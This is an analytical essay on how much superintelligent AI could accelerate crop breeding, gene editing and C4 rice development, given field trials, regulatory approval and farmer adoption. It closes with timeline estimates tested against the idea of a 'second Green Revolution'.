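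If the other terms in the breeder's equation stayed the same, cycles 15 times shorter would make the gain 15 times larger. For the gain only to double, the product of the other terms would have to fall by 87 percent, and accuracy and variation are unlikely to fall that much. The figure of 15 probably describes the best case, in one crop or one part of the programme, while most of Bayer's breeding still has to wait for field results.

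Cutting two years from the usual 10 to 15 is a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.25. Trials are much of the reason the factor is so small, because Bayer can choose parents by their DNA but still has to test varieties before selling them.

The delay also applies to gains from better AI. Suppose that at the start of 2028 a wheat programme switches to one-year breeding cycles and raises its gain from 0.9 to 3.5 percent a year. The first improved plants are ready by the end of 2028, breeders turn them into true-breeding lines by the end of 2030, and six seasons of trials end in 2036. Farmers see no benefit from the change for nine years, and then each year's new varieties are 3.5 percent better than the last. Cutting the trials to three seasons would bring the first varieties forward to the end of 2033, but it wouldn't increase the yearly gain as shorter breeding cycles do. These dates don't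 include the time farmers take to start planting the new seed.

### When water sets the limit

All these calculations assume that better genes can keep raising yields. Sorghum, a drought-tolerant grain, may be close to a limit in the United States. Demarco, Mayor and colleagues (2021), in *Physiological changes across historical sorghum hybrids released during the last six decades*, found that yields had risen by 0.4 bushels per acre a year, or about 25 kilograms per hectare. Sorghum has improved more slowly than maize, and farmers have planted less and less of it since the 1970s. The usual explanation is that companies spend less on breeding it.

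In *Understanding rates of genetic gain in sorghum*, Singh, Merchant and colleagues tested another explanation, that the plants already produce almost as much grain as their water allows. They simulated about a billion combinations of plant type, environment and farming method, using a model that calculates a sorghum plant's daily growth from its traits, the soil and the weather. For each amount of water that crop and soil give off, they set the upper limit at the yield that only 1 percent of the simulations exceeded, and compared these limits with yields from real trials. Modern hybrids reached the limit in trials where the plants did not run short of water at flowering.

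The result makes weak breeding a less convincing explanation, but the result depends on the model. The limit also applies only to the kinds of sorghum that American breeders use now. Singh and colleagues think new genetic diversity could raise the limit, and they recommend spending more to find it. Low investment may therefore still be part of the problem, if it is why breeders have kept to the same plants.

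Faster breeding helps only until yields reach such a limit. If a crop yields 20 percent less than its water supply allows, breeders who raise yields by 0.9 percent a year would take about 25 years to close the gap. At 8.8 percent a year, they would close it in under three years, and then progress would stop unless they could raise the limit.

Gene banks hold tens of thousands of sorghum samples from Africa and Asia, but breeders have studied few of them closely. Superintelligent AI could predict which ones carry useful traits, such as roots that save water for the weeks when the grain fills. In UF/IFAS's *How AI Is Changing Plant Breeding*, Charlie Messina, who led research on sorghum, suggests that breeders use AI to work out which traits improve drought tolerance, drawing on what maize breeders have learned, and to identify the genes behind those traits.

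Bringing in such genes takes time because unimproved plants also carry many genes that lower yield. Breeders need several cycles to separate the useful genes from the harmful ones, which is why Polzer and colleagues worked on a landrace by itself before crossing it with modern maize. Genomic selection and speed breeding would shorten those cycles. More accurate predictions would also help, since models trained on modern varieties contain little information about genes that those varieties lack.

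Some limits on breeding are physical. A leaf has to open its pores to take in carbon dioxide, and water escapes when it does. A smarter breeder can change when the plant opens its pores and how much of its growth goes into grain, but every kilogram of grain will still require some water. AI could also help farmers decide where to switch crops. Singh suggests using the same simulations to find where maize or sorghum is the better choice, which could raise a region's harvest without waiting for a new variety of either.

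## Engineering new crop traits and getting them planted

Breeders can only combine gene versions that already exist in a crop or in plants that will cross with it. Genetic engineers can also insert a gene from another species. The resulting plant is transgenic, which is what "genetically modified" (GM) usually means. They can also edit the plant's own DNA at a chosen place, for example to switch off a gene that turns fruit brown. An edited plant often contains no foreign DNA, so many countries regulate it more lightly than a transgenic one.

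Engineering works best for traits that depend on one or a few genes, such as herbicide resistance. Genomic selection works better for yield, which usually depends on many small genetic effects.

In Seed World's *Gene Editing Is Getting Faster. Commercialization Still Isn't* (2026), Dan Jenkins of the gene-editing company Pairwise says that editing speeds up a breeding programme but does not replace it. Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament that is critical of the technology, likewise points out that developers have to screen edited plants, cross them back to the parent lines and test them for several years in greenhouses and fields.

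### Sixteen years for one trait

The consultancy AgbioInvestor published the latest industry survey in 2022, using data from BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta. On average, a new GM trait cost $115 million and took 16.5 years to bring from discovery to market, including getting permission to grow the crop in two countries and import it into at least five. The figures for each stage come from *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024).

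| Stage | What happens | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | Researchers look for genes that might produce the trait | $2.8 million | 25.5 months |
| Late discovery | They narrow the list by testing the genes | $4.8 million | 27.7 months |
| Construct optimisation | They adjust the DNA they will insert | $13.4 million | 28.6 months |
| Event selection | They insert it into many plants and choose the best result | $21.8 million | 35.3 months |
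| Breeding and wide-area testing | Breeders cross the trait into commercial varieties and test them at many sites | $29.0 million | 78.6 months |
| Regulatory science | The company carries out safety studies | $32.9 million | 112.2 months |
| Registration | It applies for approval and answers regulators' questions | $10.3 million | 92.4 months |

The first three stages, discovery and design, account for 18 percent of the cost. Producing and testing the plants accounts for 44 percent, and approval for 38 percent.

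It is less clear how the time divides among the stages. AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) reports that the regulatory phase takes 51.1 percent of the 400 months the stages would take if companies did them one after another. In practice the stages overlap, so abolishing approval would not halve the 16.5 years. The survey's sponsor, CropLife International, represents the companies that supplied the data and wants simpler rules.

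Over ten years, the cost of developing a new crop trait fell by $21 million, but the total time to bring one to market rose from 13.1 years to 16.5.

Edited crops should be quicker. Beghin and colleagues estimate ten years if regulators treat them like conventional crops, but this relies on their assumptions that breeding and testing would take half as long and each approval stage only a year. In an older survey they cite, experts expected an edited crop to take five years under conventional rules and 11 under GM rules. Approval and market launch accounted for the whole difference.

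For some crops, neither better design nor lighter rules would save much time. Beghin and colleagues estimate that a new edited wine grape would take 19 years even under conventional rules. Identifying the edit in the laboratory takes six months of that, and field trials take 12 years. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, growers would still wait 18 and a half years.

### Rice that photosynthesises like maize

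One of the most ambitious projects in crop engineering aims to give rice the more efficient photosynthesis of maize. Rice uses C3 photosynthesis, in which an enzyme called Rubisco captures carbon dioxide directly from the air inside the leaf. Rubisco often captures oxygen by mistake, which costs the plant energy. Maize avoids most of this waste with C4 photosynthesis, which works like a pump:

1. In the outer cells of the leaf, another enzyme captures carbon dioxide and makes an acid with four carbon atoms.
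2. The acid moves into a ring of cells around the leaf's veins.
3. An enzyme there releases the carbon dioxide next to Rubisco, at a high concentration.
4. The remaining three-carbon molecule returns to the outer cells, where the cycle starts again.

John Sheehy of the International Rice Research Institute calculated that giving rice C4 photosynthesis could raise its yields by 50 percent. Participants at a workshop he called in 1999 concluded that the available methods weren't good enough, according to the C4 Rice Project. At a second meeting in 2006, 16 laboratories in 11 countries agreed to try, and the Gates Foundation began funding them in 2008. Their plan allowed at least 15 years for a prototype, as project members recall in Furbank, Kelly and von Caemmerer (2023), *Photosynthesis and food security*.

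Eighteen years later, the researchers have parts of the pump working. *Installation of C4 photosynthetic pathway enzymes in rice using a single construct* (Ermakova, Arrivault and colleagues, 2021) describes rice with five maize enzymes added. Carbon flow through the first step rose tenfold, but only to about 2 percent of the photosynthetic flow in maize, and little carbon went further. *C4 photosynthetic pathway fluxes in transgenic rice plants* (Baccolini, Arrivault and colleagues, 2026) showed that the three core reactions run in improved plants and that the rice recaptures the released carbon dioxide. The plants still don't concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco, so the calculated yield gain has not been demonstrated.

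The largest remaining obstacle is a lack of knowledge. In rice, six to nine outer cells separate neighbouring veins, while most C4 leaves have only two. Furbank and colleagues say that nobody has found all the genes that control this spacing. Biologists also don't know how one of the molecules in the cycle leaves the compartment where the plant makes it. There has been some progress on leaf structure. A preprint by Hua and colleagues, listed in the C4 Rice Project's *2026 publications* (2026), reports that editing a single gene for a cell-membrane pump gave the cells around rice veins some C4 characteristics.

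Waiting for plants to grow delays crop engineering less than it used to. Combining five genes by crossing separate lines of rice took about six years. Researchers can now put all five into one piece of DNA and get true-breeding plants less than a year after finding a line in which the genes work well. This speed-up came from better methods of assembling DNA, not from AI. Field trials of yield will come later and take as many seasons as those of any other rice.

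Engineering C4 photosynthesis into rice is a better test of superintelligent AI than engineering most other crop traits. Plants have evolved C4 photosynthesis more than 65 times, so AI could compare many natural solutions to the same problem. Each round of testing in living rice would still take about a year, but AI could test many ideas in the same round.

### What AI has contributed so far

In a 2025 *Nature* review of AI and crop design, Gao Caixia, Li Guotian and colleagues propose using AI to choose which genes to combine, design new proteins and measure plants from drones and satellites. In Aberystwyth University's *AI and biotech driving the next revolution in resilient crop development* (2025), John Doonan compares the approach to designing a bridge. However, nobody can yet calculate whether a redesigned rice leaf will work before growing it, the way an engineer can calculate whether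 a bridge will stand before building it.

In *Integrated biotechnological and artificial intelligence innovations for plant improvement*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) expect a loop of design, editing and testing to shorten breeding cycles from years to months. They name three obstacles: good data are scarce, editing tools are hard to get into the cells of many plant species, and rules differ between countries.

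The clearest results so far are better gene-editing tools. Gao's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used AI to redesign the enzymes that change single letters of DNA. The review *Designing the Future Granary* (Yan, 2026) reports that one new editor affects a much narrower stretch of DNA around its target, and another edits the DNA of mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, 14 times more efficiently. More precise editors reduce the number of failed plants, but they don't make the successful ones grow faster. In the review, designing entirely new proteins to protect crops from disease is still mainly a proposal.

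Gao's GRAPE system shortens the wait for plants to grow, though Yan's description of it doesn't mention AI. Researchers normally improve a gene by making many versions, keeping the best and repeating the process. This is quick in bacteria but very slow in plants that take months to reproduce. With GRAPE, researchers put the versions into pieces of plant virus and infect tobacco leaves. The viral DNA multiplies inside the leaf, so a round of selection no longer needs a new generation of plants.

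The team used GRAPE to improve a rice immune receptor that recognised three variants of a protein from the rice blast fungus. Within weeks, they had versions that recognised six. Yan compares this to compressing millions of years of evolution, but a receptor that works in a tobacco leaf must still be shown to protect rice in the field. The method suits only traits that show up quickly in a leaf, so it could not select for grain yield, for example. AI and GRAPE would complement each other, since GRAPE can supply the kind of data that Wu and colleagues find scarce.

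### What has reached a field

Farmers have grown GM soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale since the 1990s, but very few gene-edited crops. In *New Genetic engineering Techniques (NGT)*, a report for the Swiss environment office, Gelinsky (2026) counted three being grown in January 2026 and another 89 in development. Two of the three are maize varieties in the United States that resist insects and herbicides, and the third is a Japanese tomato intended to lower blood pressure. An industry group for GM-free food later counted four in cultivation and 108 in development, according to AgroSpectrum Asia. Both counts could miss some crops, because companies don't have to say what they sell.

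Developers described 15 of the 89 as close to market. Corteva expects to launch a dwarf maize in 2027 and a maize that resists several diseases in 2028. Inari, which uses AI to choose its edits, showed high-yielding soybeans to American farmers in demonstration plots in 2025. These soybeans are probably the closest to an AI-designed yield trait in the field, but demonstration plots are not independent yield trials.

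Launch dates often slip. One company said it would launch gene-edited strawberries in 2024, but they were still not on sale in North America in 2025. Companies can also run out of money. Benson Hill, a soybean company worth $2 billion when it went public in 2021, filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

### Approval rules in 2026

The European Union has long applied its GM rules to edited crops. A new law would treat many of them much like conventional crops if breeders could have produced the same change without editing. The online guide *Crop GE Regulations* forecast that the EU would adopt the law in summer 2026 and take two years to implement it, so the lighter rules would apply from about mid-2028. England's lighter rules came fully into force in November 2025.

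In the United States, a court struck down the Department of Agriculture's newer rules in December 2024, and the department went back to its old ones. Most edited crops still avoid full review, and developers can ask the department to confirm this in writing. The Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* reports that the department has since cut its response time for most applications by more than half. Many GM crops need a full petition, which takes far longer. The department completed 30 of these reviews between 2015 and 2025, none within the official limit of 180 days and only eight within 360. The institute favours lighter regulation, but these delays are documented.

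India exempted gene-edited plants without foreign DNA from most of its GM rules in 2022, and ISAAA's *Expert Underscores Improving Global Acceptance for Gene-edited Crops* lists it among the countries that regulate such plants lightly. The plants still need field trials. In 2025, Indian researchers were in the second year of testing an edited mustard at 16 sites and hoped to have it ready by August 2026. India has been much slower with GM crops. It approved GM cotton in 2002, and two decades later farmers still could not legally buy any other GM crop.

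These rules favour small changes, while superintelligent AI might be most useful for large ones. A plant with an AI-designed protein unlike anything in nature would probably face the longest review, and Wu and colleagues want such proteins to be strictly tested for safety. C4 rice with maize genes would also count as GM. The C4 Rice Project has begun adapting its plans to the political shift towards gene editing. Rice has its own versions of the main C4 enzymes, so researchers may be able to adjust those instead of adding the maize ones.

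### How fast farmers change seed

Farmers can adopt a new trait within a few years if the benefit is obvious and seed is easy to buy. American farmers first planted herbicide-resistant soybeans in 1996, and by 2001 they were growing them on about two-thirds of the country's soybean area. In India, GM cotton took about ten years to reach 90 percent of the cotton area.

Ordinary new varieties often spread more slowly than herbicide-tolerant ones. Swarna, an Indian rice variety from around 1980, was still among the most popular in eastern India three decades later. Farmers can see at once whether a herbicide kills the weeds and spares the crop, but a yield gain of 1 percent a year is hard to notice when the weather changes the harvest by far more. Many farmers also save their own seed, and a new variety has to suit local tastes and fields. Challinor and colleagues estimated that breeding, delivery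 and adoption can take up to 30 years for African maize.

AI could help by recommending varieties for a particular village and predicting dealers' demand for seed. Changes to the seed itself might help more. Farmers have to buy new hybrid rice seed every year because the offspring of a hybrid lose its advantages. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve breakthrough in hybrid rice cloning* (2026) describes hybrids that have normal yields and produce cloned seed, with more than 99 percent of the seeds identical to the parent in large field trials. Farmers could save and share this seed, but companies would have less reason to sell it because customers would need to buy it only once.

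### A second Green Revolution

In his essay's section on economic development, Amodei writes that AI could bring a "second Green Revolution". The first, from the 1960s, spread high-yielding wheat and rice through much of the developing world. He lists better fertilisers, pesticides, automation and land use among the sources of past gains, and hopes AI will find more such improvements and make supply chains more efficient. This is one of his guesses for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, but he gives no specific date or yield figure for it. For health, by contrast, he guesses that perhaps half of the benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries in that time.

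According to a study described by Fourie in *Why Should We Thank Neil Armstrong for Our Daily Bread?*, the varieties of the first Green Revolution raised yields by an average of 44 percent across 90 countries between 1965 and 2010. That is about 0.8 percent a year. Achieving the same gain in ten years would take 3.7 percent a year, about the rate of genetic gain that a wheat programme might reach with one-year breeding cycles. But that rate describes the newest varieties, and average yields on farms would have to rise just as fast. The same study estimates that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have left income per person 17 percent lower in 2010.

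Specific forecasts for farming under superintelligent AI are rare. The companies promise new varieties within a few years using today's AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast technology as a whole. The table gives a rough estimate of the years each stage above would add, assuming superintelligent AI arrives at the start of 2028. The simple trait in the table is an edit to one or two genes in a crop such as rice or maize.

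| Stage | Simple trait, cautious | Simple trait, optimistic | C4 rice, cautious | C4 rice, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the genes and design the change | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Grow the plants and choose the best | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Breed into local varieties and test in fields | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Finish approval after the trials | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| First sale | Start of 2036 | Start of 2031 | Start of 2049 | Start of 2035 |
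| Spread to most farmers who will use it | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Widespread use | Start of 2051 | Start of 2036 | Start of 2064 | Start of 2040 |

For the simple trait, the time to first sale falls from Beghin and colleagues' ten years to eight, or to three in the optimistic case, which are speed-up factors of 1.25 and 3.3. The optimistic case needs two growing seasons a year and a regulator that finishes its work during the trials. C4 rice has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows when researchers would succeed without advanced AI. Its discovery phase takes eight years, or two in the optimistic case, which allows about one round of experiments on new plants per year.

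The two C4 cases end 24 years apart. Finding the genes accounts for six of those years and farmers' uptake for ten, so even a forecaster who predicts the science correctly could be badly wrong about when the crop will be widely grown.

Even in the optimistic case, C4 rice would have been on sale for only three years when Amodei's ten years ended at the start of 2038. A second Green Revolution by then would have to come mainly from simpler traits, faster breeding and improvements that need no new seed, such as better use of fertiliser and less waste between farm and market.
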